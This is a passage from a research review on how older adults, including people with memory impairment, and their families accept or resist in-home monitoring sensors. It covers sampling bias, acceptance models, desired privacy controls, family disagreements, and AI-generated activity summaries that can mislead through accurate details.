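As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers invite 100 people, 30 join, and 27 of the 30 are content a year later. The published acceptance rate would be 90%. The true rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 70 would have accepted the system, to 97%, if all of them would have. Better interviews with the participants cannot narrow that range, because it depends on the 70 people nobody interviewed.

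r is not necessarily zero, because people also turn down research over the paperwork, the visits or the memory tests, and some of them might accept a sensor from their own doctor. But r can be very low. Berridge's *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* reports on 49 interviews with residents, relatives and staff in six low-income apartment buildings for independent older people, including residents who had used a sensor system and given it up. Staff had been offering the system for six years, and 98% of the residents who were offered it said no. The views of the 2% who accepted could not represent the residents as a whole.

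Broader surveys include more people who would refuse monitoring, though most respondents have probably never lived with a monitoring system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Survey* (2026), which used a nationally representative American sample, identified privacy concerns as a top barrier to older adults adopting technology for ageing, a category much wider than home sensors.

Eligibility rules also bias samples, though not always towards acceptance of monitoring. The San Antonio team required reliable internet and some experience with computers and email. Choi (2019), in *IN-HOME MONITORING AND PRIVACY CONCERNS AMONG OLDER ADULTS*, interviewed 170 people at senior centres in South Korea and found that those who used the internet well were less willing to share monitoring data, as were the younger ones. Excluding people without computer skills could therefore make a sample warier of monitoring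 than the population it represents.

Choi also found that people who lived alone were less willing to share information. The odds of agreeing to share information about toileting were 4.5 times as high among people who lived with others. For vital signs, such as heart rate, the odds were 20.5 times as high, though that figure is surely imprecise given the sample of 170. Families most often consider sensors for people who live alone, so this group's reluctance matters more than an average across all older adults would suggest.

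### Trust in the team

The Philadelphia participants talked about the sensor and the people behind it as if they were the same thing. They felt safe because someone had explained the sensor beforehand, shown them what the images looked like, and not asked personal questions. A 69-year-old woman insisted on the follow-up visits: "You can't do this without coming back and talking with us." Eight people needed someone to explain their gait data before it was useful to them.

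A company that sends a sensor by post offers none of this, so the approval may not extend to its product. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which healthy older people trusted home monitoring more when a university or public body offered it than when a private company did. The Philadelphia team could also promise that no third party would receive the data, which CarePredict could not do because it has 19 subcontractors.

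Choi's interviewees, however, were more willing to share their data with family and hospitals than with researchers, government agencies or insurers, and 13.5% would have shared it with nobody. They were asked about researchers in general, whereas the people in Philadelphia probably trusted their researchers because they had met them during visits to their flats every three months. If so, a university's name alone would not be enough to earn that trust.

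Regular visits may also have influenced the answers. In San Antonio, the average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6 to 1 over the year. Mathews and colleagues suggest that the easing of the pandemic and the extra social contact of taking part may have helped. If the visits cheered people up, some of their satisfaction may have come from the visits rather than the device. In Philadelphia, a member of the research team carried out the exit interviews, and it is awkward to criticise a device to someone from the team that brought it, especially if you live alone and like the company.

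### Imagining a sensor and living with one

In much of the literature, people judge a device they have only heard about or tried briefly. *Use of in-home activity monitoring technologies in older adult veterans* (Leese, Dorociak and colleagues, 2021) noted that few studies had asked people who had used home monitoring for more than a day or two. People who only imagine having a sensor often sound more alarmed than people who have one. In the discussion sessions for *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, adults over 50 were very concerned about who would see the data and under what conditions.

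The evidence is mixed on whether older adults worry less about monitoring once they have experienced it. In the Philadelphia interviews, people who had pictured a camera relaxed when they saw a silhouette. In the Oregon survey, participants became more concerned after a year of real monitoring. Both findings could be true if experience reduces the worry about being seen while the worry about data grows, but no study here followed the two kinds of privacy separately over time.

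Asking people about hypothetical devices can also overstate their willingness to be monitored. Hackett and colleagues interviewed 17 volunteers about smartphone monitoring. Afterward, 76% said they would be likely to join a future study, and 94% agreed to let recruiters contact them. But agreeing to be contacted is a much smaller commitment than letting software log one's movements and messages for a year.

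### What researchers count as acceptance

The studies are hard to add together, because each team asked for a different kind of yes.

| Study | Participants | What they lived with | What the team asked or measured | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 30 people with MCI | Depth sensor, 12 months | Views on trust, obtrusiveness and privacy | Large majority positive |
| Boise and colleagues | 119 people with MCI or normal cognition | Home and computer monitoring, one year | Acceptance of monitoring and willingness to share data | Over 72% willing, 60% concerned |
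| Mathews and colleagues | 7 people, mostly unimpaired | Motion and door sensors, watch, one year | Satisfaction | 6 of 7 with the technology, 7 of 7 on privacy |
| Leese and colleagues | 30 veterans, half with MCI | Watch and online questionnaires, 7 months | Agreement with statements such as "The watch is comfortable" | Ratings predicted how regularly people wore the watch |
| Johnson and colleagues | 8 care residents, 4 with dementia | Ceiling radar and pendant, 9 to 12 months | Interpretation of long interviews | Comfort, sometimes after early dislike |
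| Hackett and colleagues | 17 people with normal cognition | Nothing yet | Likelihood of joining a future study | 76% likely |

Finding a watch comfortable, being satisfied after a year of monitoring and being willing to share data with one's doctor are different measures of acceptance. It is also uncertain how acceptance differs between people with MCI and people with normal cognition. Boise and colleagues found few differences between the two groups. Leese and colleagues expected veterans with MCI to be more positive, but this group felt less ready for digital technology and needed more repair visits, though they used the devices as consistently as the others. With only 15 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. Its sample was also entirely white and almost entirely male, nearly the opposite of the Philadelphia sample.

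The link that Leese and colleagues found between attitudes and wear is useful because it connects questionnaire answers to behavior. Only devices that need the person's cooperation allow this comparison. A watch left in a drawer records nothing, so the number of days it is worn is a rough measure of willingness to use it. Motion and depth sensors keep recording whatever the person thinks of them, so complete data from a passive system shows only that nobody switched it off. Evidence of reluctance then has to come from elsewhere, such as a resident wearing a coat indoors or pulling a sensor off the wall.

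### Forgetting that it is there

Many people stop noticing sensors. Even the Philadelphia participants who were concerned at first said they eventually forgot about the device, and one of the care residents had to remind herself that it was there. *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults Aged 50 Years* reports the same finding from earlier research on sensors that recorded electricity use, light, temperature and movement.

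Forgetting about a sensor could reasonably count as acceptance. People forget about smoke alarms too, and nobody thinks they secretly object to them. A forgotten sensor is no longer obtrusive, meaning it doesn't feel prominent or unwelcome, and its owner has probably stopped rearranging the day around it. If monitoring has to happen, forgetting about it is better than being constantly aware of it.

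But forgetting a sensor removes the discomfort without showing whether the person wants it there. When people with memory problems say they didn't notice a sensor, this may be partly because of their impairment, and none of the interviews can separate the effects of good design from those of poor memory. People also mainly lose awareness of the device itself, so they could still become uneasy about where the data goes, as the Oregon participants may have done.

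Some older adults remain aware that they are being monitored. In *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, some people barely noticed the sensors, while others found their light intrusive at night. Some became more active because they knew a sensor was measuring their activity. One woman in Philadelphia walked more carefully in her living room, as the researchers had hoped, but she did so because she did not want anybody to see her fall on a recording.

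People who are resigned to monitoring can look as if they have got used to it. David, a care resident with a progressive illness, shrugged and said he had not thought about the technology at all. When asked to say more, he talked about bigger losses, such as the strength in his arms and legs, and about the people who "age you in place". Later he saw a benefit, because the sensor could let him stay in his room as he got sicker.

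Eliza's regret when the system was taken down is better evidence of acceptance than not noticing it, because she wanted it once she had been reminded that it existed. Researchers could collect the same kind of evidence from every participant. At the end of the year, they could point to the sensor, explain again what it records and who sees the data, and offer to leave it or remove it that afternoon. The share of people who kept it would measure acceptance much better than a satisfaction score does, provided that the team also counted people who had already left the study.

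## What makes people accept or refuse?

A team could measure how many people accept a sensor by offering to remove it and counting those who keep it, but the team would still not know why they accept it. Most explanations start from general models of technology acceptance, which researchers first developed for the workplace. An office worker can learn a new program, form an opinion of it and decide how much to use it, but someone with dementia who is monitored by a ceiling radar may do none of these things.

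### Models of acceptance

The technology acceptance model (TAM) is the simplest model of acceptance. It holds that people who find a technology useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, which leads to use. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT) builds on TAM. According to *Investigating the Acceptability of an Interactive Television Intervention Promoting Social Links*, its four main influences are how much people expect the technology to help, how much effort they expect it to take, what others think, and practical support such as instructions. A second version, for consumers, added enjoyment, value for money and habit, though enjoyment and habit matter little for a motion sensor that nobody has to touch.

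*Elderly and technology tools* describes the senior technology acceptance model (STAM), which Chen and Chan developed from a study of 1,012 people aged 55 and over in Hong Kong. STAM extends the technology acceptance model by adding people's confidence with technology, anxiety about it, health and abilities, and social relationships.

These models predict intentions fairly well. *Eyes on privacy* reports that TAM and UTAUT explain 40% to 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a technology. The link to actual use is weaker. Suppose beliefs explain half the variation in intention, which is a correlation of about 0.71, and intention has a correlation of 0.5 with use (a figure invented for the example). If beliefs affect use only through intention, their correlation with use is

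0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35,

and they explain 0.35², or about 12%, of the variation in use.

*Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence and found that intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with actual use, but that perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. The Hong Kong results are similar. According to *The Factors Influencing Older Adults’ Decisions Surrounding Adoption of Technology*, usefulness and ease of use predicted people's attitudes, but attitudes did not significantly predict use. Confidence, anxiety, health and support from other people did. A daughter may therefore convince her father that a wristband is useful, and he may still not wear it.

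### Where memory loss breaks the models

In *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues (2025) point out that the acceptance models TAM and UTAUT were not developed with data from older people with cognitive impairment. STAM allows for ordinary ageing but not for impairment. They reviewed 83 studies of people with MCI who lived independently. The standard factors of usefulness and ease of use still mattered at that stage, and people generally found the technology useful but not entirely easy to use. The evidence on monitoring is limited, though, because over a third of the products were for cognitive training and 61 of the studies had fewer than 20 participants.

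Acceptance models can fail in dementia because they assume that the user judges the technology. *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* explains that when impairment is moderate to severe, caregivers often choose the technology, operate it and decide whether it works. If a son fills in a questionnaire about a sensor's usefulness, his answers might predict whether he keeps paying for it, but they would reveal little about whether his mother minds it.

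The models also assume that an opinion lasts long enough to guide behaviour. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of wearable devices. In 12 of them, people's memory of the device affected whether they wore it. In one study, participants needed constant reminders and could change their minds from one day to the next. Some people forgot what the device was for, which could leave them confused and agitated.

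Passive monitoring causes a further problem because it gives the person nothing to use, so someone can live with a motion sensor for years without forming an intention about it. The rapid review *Acceptance and impact of Technology-Enabled Care (TEC) among community-dwelling older adults* instead treats acceptance as a process in which experience with a device keeps changing people's trust and sense of control. This view suits monitoring better, but it makes acceptance harder to predict, since a person's answer may change over time.

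### Obtrusiveness

In 2006, Brian Hensel, George Demiris and Karen Courtney developed a framework based on what bothers people. They defined obtrusiveness as being undesirably prominent, physically or psychologically, and divided it into 22 categories grouped into eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What can bother people |
|---|---|
| Physical | Dependence on the device, discomfort, noise, obstruction, a look that does not fit |
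| Usability | Difficulty of use, extra time and effort |
| Privacy | Invasion of personal information, violation of the personal space of the home |
| Function | Malfunction, inaccurate measurement, limits on going out, no perceived use |
| Human interaction | Fewer visits, no human response in an emergency, strained relationships |
| Self-concept | A symbol of lost independence, embarrassment |
| Routine | Disrupted activities, new rituals |
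| Sustainability | Cost, worry about future needs |

Hamblin (2017), in *Telecare, obtrusiveness, acceptance and use*, applied the framework to 60 people over 65 in two parts of England who had telecare (alarms and sensors linked to a monitoring centre). Twenty-five of them had cognitive impairment. Researchers visited participants four to six times over six to nine months to see how they lived with the devices. The framework mostly fitted, but Hamblin added two influences, which were how much control people feel they have and how much information and support they get.

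Privacy hardly came up in these homes. Hamblin suggests this may be because many participants had only a pendant alarm, which sends nothing until somebody presses it. The finding is therefore not evidence that people would be comfortable with a sensor that records all night.

Engineers often use "unobtrusive" as if it meant "private". *Lost in translation?*, a review of research on AI-based assistance at home, found "unobtrusive", "non-intrusive" or "non-invasive" in 132 articles, widely used as synonyms. Some articles called wearables unobtrusive, while others called systems unobtrusive because they had no wearables. A hidden microphone would count as unobtrusive in most of Hensel's physical categories, but it would collect far more data than a pendant.

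### Felt need

*Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, a study from Stony Brook University in New York, surveyed 112 people aged 50 and over who lived independently and held 11 discussion sessions with them between 2018 and 2022. Participants rated their comfort with contactless sensors in four situations: in general, when home alone, when sick, and with a health problem that needed continuous monitoring.

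People were more comfortable with sensors when they needed them more. The odds of accepting as many sensors as necessary were 1.46 times as high when home alone as in general, and 2.21 times as high when sick. The increase was largest in private rooms. The odds of accepting several sensors in the bedroom were 3.66 times as high when sick as when healthy, compared with 1.75 times in the kitchen. For example, if 20% of people would accept several bedroom sensors when healthy, an odds ratio of 3.66 means that about 48% would when sick.

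These people were imagining an illness. But in the discussions, those who had recently started living alone were more interested in sensors, as were some whose friends had had a stroke, a heart attack or a fall. People seem to consider monitoring seriously after an event that makes the danger real to them. Memory loss may weaken this effect, since a woman who forgets she left the stove on has less reason to feel she needs help.

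People with MCI often thought that they would need the technology only later, or that somebody else needed it. One participant in the review by Schmidt and colleagues said a telecare system "would be useful for me if I had more deficits". Some of Hamblin's participants thought the alarm was there to reassure their carers. They put it on when they expected a visit and took it off when they were alone and would have needed it.

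### What the data shows and who receives it

The Stony Brook participants objected so strongly to any picture of the body, including thermal and depth images, that the engineers switched to a radio sensor that produces no images. The Philadelphia participants mostly accepted a depth sensor, but they had volunteered for it and seen its silhouettes.

Other people's presence also affects what seems private. In the *Eyes on privacy* survey, people rated from 1 to 6 how willing they would be to use a home camera that detects accidents. The average was 4.07 for accidents during housework, 3.78 during social activities and 3.57 during intimate ones such as showering. Respondents' overall objections to filming social activities were nearly as strong as those to filming intimate ones. At Stony Brook, participants did not want their families to know when they were entertaining, and did not want sensors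 to monitor visiting grandchildren.

About 80% of the Stony Brook participants would regularly share sensor data with doctors, nurses or social workers, and 71% with family. Fewer than 60% would share it with paid carers, friends, neighbours or a monitoring company. The company usually receives the data first, so a system can depend on a recipient that many users would not have chosen. In *What makes AI useful for older adults?* (Green, 2026), Andy Miller of AARP argues that even the best tool will struggle if people do not trust its source.

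Trust also depends on what people expect a recipient to do with the information. Participants at Stony Brook feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving home. Stronger encryption would not ease that fear. Yet some of the same participants, who cared for relatives with cognitive decline, welcomed monitoring in that role because it would let them run errands without worrying.

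In the nursing-home study that Peterson and colleagues describe, relatives and staff were not worried about privacy because they felt well informed and saw body measurements as impersonal. Software can infer a lot from such measurements, so their confidence may rest partly on a misunderstanding.

### Stigma, false alarms and cost

Many people in Hamblin's study tucked their pendant alarms under their clothes, which made the alarms harder to reach in an emergency. A woman in her nineties wanted a gold chain instead of the cord, and joked that "when the gold ones come out I want to be first on the list". Others felt that a pendant worn with a walking aid marked them as old before their time. Stigma came up in 13 of the 58 studies in the review by Peterson and colleagues. In one, a man refused a wrist device because his wife was tagging him "like a dog". The reviewers expect the stigma to fade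 as smartwatches become ordinary. That seems likely for watches, but it would not help with a device that only people with dementia wear.

False alarms made some of Hamblin's participants take their devices off at night, in the shower or, in a few cases, for good. Carers were often more tolerant of false alarms because the device reassured them. The wearer has to deal with the noise, the voice from the monitoring centre and the worry about having bothered someone, so a false-alarm rate that a carer accepts may be too high for the wearer.

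People who cannot afford a sensor may have no objection to monitoring. Stony Brook participants on fixed incomes asked who would repair the equipment and at what price. *Benefits and barriers associated with the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, covered 163 articles, of which 110 mentioned usability as a barrier, 69 social acceptance and 44 cost. These counts show how often researchers raised each problem, and a problem they seldom ask about can still keep people from buying the equipment.

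Internet access also affects who has the chance to accept or refuse these technologies. Peterson and colleagues found connectivity problems in 10 of their 58 studies, and warn that requiring fast Wi-Fi favours wealthier and more technically confident participants.

### Culture and stage of impairment

The evidence on how culture affects acceptance is poor. Many of the MCI studies that Schmidt and colleagues reviewed reported little cultural diversity in their samples. Peterson and colleagues cite a study with Anishinaabe people, an Indigenous group in Canada and the United States, in which some participants feared that tracking would offend proud older members of the community. These participants were predicting other people's reactions, so the study doesn't show that those older people would refuse, but it is a reason to ask them.

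The stage of impairment changes what people want from a device. People with early dementia preferred devices with several functions, such as a watch that also reported their health, while people with severe dementia wanted or used only simple features such as the clock. Peterson and colleagues suggest that less noticeable devices, or ones out of reach, may suit people who are more likely to remove them. Some researchers and carers already put wearables on people's backs, where they are harder to remove. This produces more hours of data, but it means wearing time can't be used to measure acceptance.

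MCI may also change how worries about monitoring develop. In the Oregon survey by Boise and colleagues, people with normal cognition became less comfortable with video monitoring over a year, while those with MCI did not. After the year, people with MCI were also less likely to worry that someone could use the information to harm them. Boise and colleagues suggest that people with MCI may know their independence is at risk, or may pay less attention to news about data leaks. Comfort reported on a questionnaire therefore may not reflect a considered choice.

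### What 825 adults wanted to control

*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on control. In June 2020, the team sent a survey to the 2,434 members of an American online research panel and analysed the answers of 825 people. Their average age was 64, and 496 were over 64. The team classed 201 as having memory problems because they reported such problems or had seen a doctor about them. None took a cognitive test for the survey, so these 201 are not a sample of people with MCI or dementia.

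Respondents imagined that their main supporter wanted to use a technology. Among those who drove, 71% were somewhat or very comfortable with the supporter tracking their location at the wheel. For audio recording at home to detect changes in brain health, 58% were somewhat or very comfortable, but only 28% were very comfortable. For a video-call robot that the supporter could steer around the home, 62% were somewhat or very comfortable in normal times and 73% during the pandemic.

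The survey then asked about five ways to control such technology. Experts in ageing and technology had suggested them in an earlier study to reduce risk.

| Control option | Very or extremely important | Extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a technology at home when one wants privacy | 94% | 74% |
| Controlling when the video robot is on | 88% | 62% |
| Trying a technology before deciding to keep it | 84% | 44% |
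| Reminders of what information it collects | 76% | 41% |
| Check-ins about whether one has changed one's mind | 67% | 26% |

Berridge and colleagues note that many elder care products do not offer these controls as standard. The check-in, the option closest to repeated consent, scored lowest. Perhaps people who feel sure of their memory expect to speak up if they change their minds.

A statistical analysis grouped the respondents by their pattern of answers. Only 18 people (2%) found most of the controls unimportant. 28% rated nearly all of them very or extremely important, 29% rated most somewhat to very important, and 41% valued most of them highly but cared much less about check-ins.

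Women were less comfortable than men with audio recording (odds ratio 0.56). Since 58% of all respondents were comfortable with it, this implies that roughly 53% of women and 67% of men were. Women were also less comfortable with the robot in normal times, and they made up 73% of the group that valued controls most, compared with 65% of the whole sample. Berridge and colleagues suggest that experience of harassment, stalking or leaks of sexual images may explain the difference, but the survey had no questions about these experiences.

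People who lived alone were less comfortable with all three technologies, as in Choi's South Korean interviews, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for marital status, age and other traits. People with a degree were less comfortable with the robot, while those confident with computers were more comfortable with it.

Respondents who had a parent with dementia were more comfortable with the robot and tended to care less about the controls, perhaps because they had seen how hard care is without help. Older respondents were more comfortable with location tracking, and younger ones cared more about the controls. These results don't support the common prediction that future generations will stop caring about privacy in old age, although people's views may change as they age.

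People with and without memory problems did not differ significantly in their comfort with the technologies or in their wish for control. The smaller group had 201 people, so the survey could have missed modest differences, but it would probably have detected a large one. The survey gives designers no reason to assume that people who worry about their memory want less control.

The sample limits all of these results. It was 96% white, so the team could not compare ethnic groups. About three-quarters had a college degree, compared with 32% of American adults, and every respondent over 65 used the internet, compared with 75% of that age group nationally. Familiarity with computers probably made respondents more comfortable than average, and education probably made them less so, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Most respondents had also presumably never lived with the devices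 they rated.

### Is privacy the price of safety?

Researchers often explain acceptance as older adults trading some privacy for safety, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. Schmidt and colleagues report that people with MCI would share personal data or their location with doctors or carers in an emergency. The Stony Brook participants accepted more sensors when they imagined being sick. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, a 2026 review, found that older people felt both protected from falls and uncomfortable at being watched.

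But *Eyes on privacy* cites one study in which older adults set privacy concerns aside mainly when they felt in control, and another in which they did so as long as the system was reliable. A system with many false alarms and no off switch meets neither condition, yet a family could still present it as necessary for staying safe.

The Stony Brook participants became more willing to share data with paid carers (odds ratio 1.67) and monitoring companies (1.34), but their willingness to share with doctors and family did not change. If illness simply made people trade privacy for safety, they should have become more willing to share with everybody. The results fit contextual integrity better, because doctors already have an accepted role in a person's health, while a monitoring company gains one only when the person needs monitoring.

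Some people accept monitoring because the alternatives are worse. Hamblin describes participants who saw telecare as the "least worst option" compared with a care home or moving house. Their choice was sensible, but it does not show how much they value privacy, since they might have refused the device if a visiting carer had been available at the same price.

Berridge's figures suggest that people can seem inconsistent about privacy because the products on sale don't offer what they want. If 58% were comfortable with audio recording and 94% strongly wanted a pause function, at least 52% (58 + 94 − 100) held both views. Those views are consistent, since a person can want a recorder that can be switched off. But if the only product on sale has no switch, that person has to act as if one of the two preferences did not matter. This offers another explanation for the "privacy paradox", the claim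 that people say they care about privacy and then give their data away, which some take to mean that the concern is shallow.

People may take off a pendant at night or unplug a bed mat to pause a device that has no pause setting. Researchers who count users would classify them as having accepted monitoring, while researchers who measure hours of use would classify them as noncompliant. Neither measure shows that they may want the device for only part of the day.

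Berridge and colleagues conclude that people's comfort depends on having the controls, but their survey does not test this. Respondents rated their comfort before they saw the list of controls, so it is unclear whether the 58% had assumed they could switch the recorder off, or whether a pause would have persuaded the other 42%. An experiment could settle this by describing the same device to two random groups and including a pause button in only one group's description. Respondents also rated the importance of the controls without having to weigh a pause against the chance of falling during it, and support might drop below 94% if they did.

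Companies have resisted pause buttons because a person with dementia might forget to turn the system back on. Berridge and colleagues propose a timer that turns monitoring back on automatically and signals when it does. A one-hour pause each day would leave only about 4% of the time unmonitored, but a person who used it to shower would be unmonitored when falls are a particular danger. Pauses can also reveal private information. If a daughter's app shows "paused, 9 to 11 p.m." every Friday, she could guess that her father has company. To prevent this, the app would have to hide the pauses, but then she couldn't tell whether he had paused the system or was just having a quiet evening.

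## Why do older adults and their families disagree?

Most of the reassurance from monitoring goes to relatives, who can work or sleep without calling to check, while the sensors record the older adult's naps, visitors and bathroom trips. If a father pauses his sensors on a Friday evening, he gets a few hours to himself, but his daughter doesn't know whether he has fallen. Older adults also benefit if monitoring brings help sooner after a fall, but the sensors record them every day, including the majority of days when they don't fall.

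Relatives seem to know that they benefit most from monitoring. Sharma, Braakman-Jansen and colleagues surveyed 464 Dutch caregivers of people with cognitive impairment who lived alone, in *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults*. The caregivers rated unobtrusive sensors 3.72 out of 5 for supporting their own care work and 3.27 for helping the older person live independently. Both ratings are probably higher than an average family would give, because the caregivers had seen only pictures of such a system and all of them already used a digital care platform.

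### Ten mothers and their children

Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children. The women lived alone, were 77 on average, and had several chronic illnesses. The meal service did not invite anyone who showed signs of dementia. The interviewer saw each mother and child separately, described three technologies using the example of a fictional woman, and asked them to explain each technology in their own words.

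Every mother could explain what the device collected, who received the information and how, but all ten children thought their mothers would not understand. Seven of the children did not think full understanding was important, and one daughter, thinking of a camera, said "the less, the better". Nine of the ten were confident that they could talk their mothers into using the device.

| Technology | Mothers open to using it | Children open to their mothers using it |
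|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors at home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera, 24 hours | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No mother favoured a technology that her child opposed, so the gaps between the columns mean that one pair disagreed about location tracking, three about sensors and six about cameras. If mother and child were equally likely to be the one in favour, the same side would be in favour in all six camera disagreements only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03). Ten pairs are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and these families were judging devices they had never used.

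Parents and their adult children defined privacy similarly, as doing what you please without others watching or knowing your business, but they disagreed about how much a device would affect it. Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mothers' privacy. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly for privacy reasons. Another mother said sensors would make her feel that the Gestapo was checking on her, while her daughter described her as "very adaptable and cooperative".

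Some children gave different answers depending on whose place they imagined themselves in. One wanted the technology as a caregiver but would not have wanted it in their mother's position. A son thought his mother could eventually be persuaded to accept it but said it would be too much for him. The disagreement seems to come largely from who is being watched, so explaining the technology better would not remove it.

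The mothers worried about losing small freedoms. One would have been afraid to "cheat" by taking food from the fridge in front of a camera. Most had some concern about romantic relationships, including whether their children would learn of a same-sex one. One woman who opposed sensors said at the end of her interview that she was in love and felt 35 again. Berridge and Wetle use such examples to criticise the idea that older people trade privacy for independence. A woman who stops seeing someone because a sensor would reveal it loses some privacy and some independence.

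Some mothers wanted their children to know where they were if somebody attacked them, but disliked the idea of their children knowing at other times. One was doubtful at first but ended by saying that perhaps she should feel appreciated. Such gratitude may explain why so many children expected to persuade their mothers.

None of these mothers had a known cognitive impairment, but there is similar evidence about people with dementia. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 pairs in which caregivers underestimated how much people with mild to moderate dementia cared about autonomy, control, family, burden and safety. Relatives therefore did not simply overestimate how much the other person valued safety. In a later presentation, Berridge (2024) notes that caregivers tend to leave people with dementia out of the decision because the conversation is difficult, especially when the two disagree.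 Families that expect a refusal may therefore avoid asking, and a relative may end up consenting on the person's behalf.

### What an older woman hides from her son

Older adults already control what their children know about them, without using any technology. To study how they do this, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten pairs of older adults and their informal caregivers three times, about a week apart. The older adults were 64 to 86, had low incomes or lived in low-income areas, and reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing. One had been diagnosed with MCI and none with dementia.

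One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and had a catheter. She could not put on her trousers, so a neighbour came every morning to help, and a couple of other friends also helped her dress. She left her front door unlocked so they could get in. She kept this arrangement secret from her son, who had a full-time job and three college-age children and sometimes got angry that she did not call him more often.

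Many of the other participants also hid signs of frailty from their children while telling neighbours or friends about them. Participants told whoever drove them to an appointment the time and the destination but not the reason. One participant left cash and cheques on a table by the front door so that whoever went to the bank for her did not need to enter the bedroom.

An AI agent that shared everything with the family would probably expose the dressing arrangement within days, since a visitor at the same time every morning is easy to spot in sensor data. Her son might then reasonably tell her to lock the door and offer to come himself or pay an aide. But she would no longer decide who sees her half-dressed, and he would start to see her as someone who needs care. The neighbour, who agreed to help a friend, would have her visits reported to a stranger.

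She could also lose her role in the arrangement, because a paid aide would not need anything from her in return. She had looked after a neighbour's young grand-nephew when the neighbour had to go out, and sat with a friend's husband while the friend was away. Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume full transparency is good for older adults, although earlier care-coordination systems usually aimed for it.

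The secrecy also does harm. Participants lived among piles of belongings with narrow paths between them, skipped meals, put off bathing and cancelled medical appointments. They did not ask for help, and the caregivers who saw these problems said nothing. Leaving a door unlocked is also dangerous. Some participants probably made a move more likely by hiding their difficulties to avoid one. The team suggests that software could first pass a small practical task to someone nearby, and only later send distant relatives a brief summary.

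Nobody has tested that idea in these households. The team did not build an agent or ask participants to imagine one. Only one of the ten pairs was a parent and an adult child, so the study's findings about adult children come mostly from their parents. The team did not interview the son of the woman in the wheelchair, and he may know more than she thinks.

### An accurate summary can still mislead

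An obvious compromise is to let the older adult delete information before a relative sees it. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, tried this for three months with a healthy 81-year-old American woman and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. Her flat had 33 sensors and she wore a smartwatch. Each morning an AI model wrote a summary of the previous 24 hours, and she had about an hour to remove sentences or the whole summary. If she did nothing, it went to her son.

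Before the trial she had been comfortable with sharing everything, and she removed only ten sentences, on three of the 90 days with a summary. But in the regular check-ins she worried that true statements could add up to a false picture. One summary might describe her as mostly sedentary and list her movements around the kitchen. Each sentence was correct, but together they suggested that she never went out, when she walked her dog every day. The home sensors captured far more of her time indoors than her watch did of her time outdoors.

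She also worried that her heart-rate readings would alarm her son, but he thought an occasional low reading at night was nothing to discuss. They rarely talked about health, so she could not tell how he would react. Li and colleagues chose a family without a care crisis, and tensions may be greater where there is one. The deletion option would work less well for someone with memory loss, who would have to remember the day to notice that the summary misrepresented it, and then delete it within the hour.

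*A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (2026) proposes sending adult children AI-generated pictures instead of raw video. These would hide the parent's body, but a daily picture of a woman in her kitchen could give the same false impression as the text.

### What relatives want to know, and what they would rather not see

The Dutch caregivers mostly wanted to hear about emergencies. They rated sensors at 4.09 out of 5 for emergencies and 3.50 for daily life. Among those who answered the questions about falls, 50% wanted to know immediately and another 44% within five minutes. For information about ordinary days, 58% preferred to check for themselves when they had time. If the person became agitated, 48% wanted the system to contact professional carers directly.

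Many families could therefore settle part of their disagreement by sending relatives only emergency alerts, since relatives value daily-life information less and it exposes the parent most. The sensors would still have to run all day to detect an emergency, so this would limit what relatives see more than what the company receives. Some relatives would also refuse this arrangement. The relatives Li and colleagues interviewed before their trial mostly wanted more detail than the sample summaries gave, and one wanted "as much as possible".

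Monitoring can burden family members with more information. In *Low-Fidelity Prototype of a Sensor-Dependent Interaction Platform*, Sharma, Grotenhuijs and colleagues showed six adult children a short video of a sensing system and let them try a mock-up of its app. One said that anyone who is worried wants to see everything but cannot do anything with it. Another said they would feel compelled to drive over after seeing something worrying, when a quick phone call would have been enough before. A third pointed out that if three people receive the same alert, each may leave it to the others.

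Some relatives have their own concerns about monitoring. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, interviewed 20 family caregivers of people with MCI in Guiyang, China. One son who had put a camera in his mother's room to check on her felt uncomfortable when it showed her changing clothes or resting. In another family, a camera the community had installed to stop the father getting lost also covered the living room, so it recorded the whole household. A third caregiver noticed a connection fault and feared that strangers could see into the home.

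Chen and colleagues recommend keeping monitoring out of bedrooms and bathrooms and letting families switch it off temporarily. The son's discomfort might lead him to accept these limits, which would also help his mother. But they interviewed only caregivers, so the study does not show whether she objected or even knew that he could see her.

Relatives also disagree among themselves. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* reports interviews with people without siblings about caring for parents from far away. Some would value the reassurance of monitoring. Others thought a child who lives too far away to help quickly has little justification for seeing a parent's health data. One participant imagined a parent objecting, "You are my child, not my doctor." In terms of contextual integrity, the parent's heart rate would be going to the wrong recipient. Other participants held more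 traditional ideas of family duty and weighed access against confidentiality differently.

### Does monitoring lead to restrictions?

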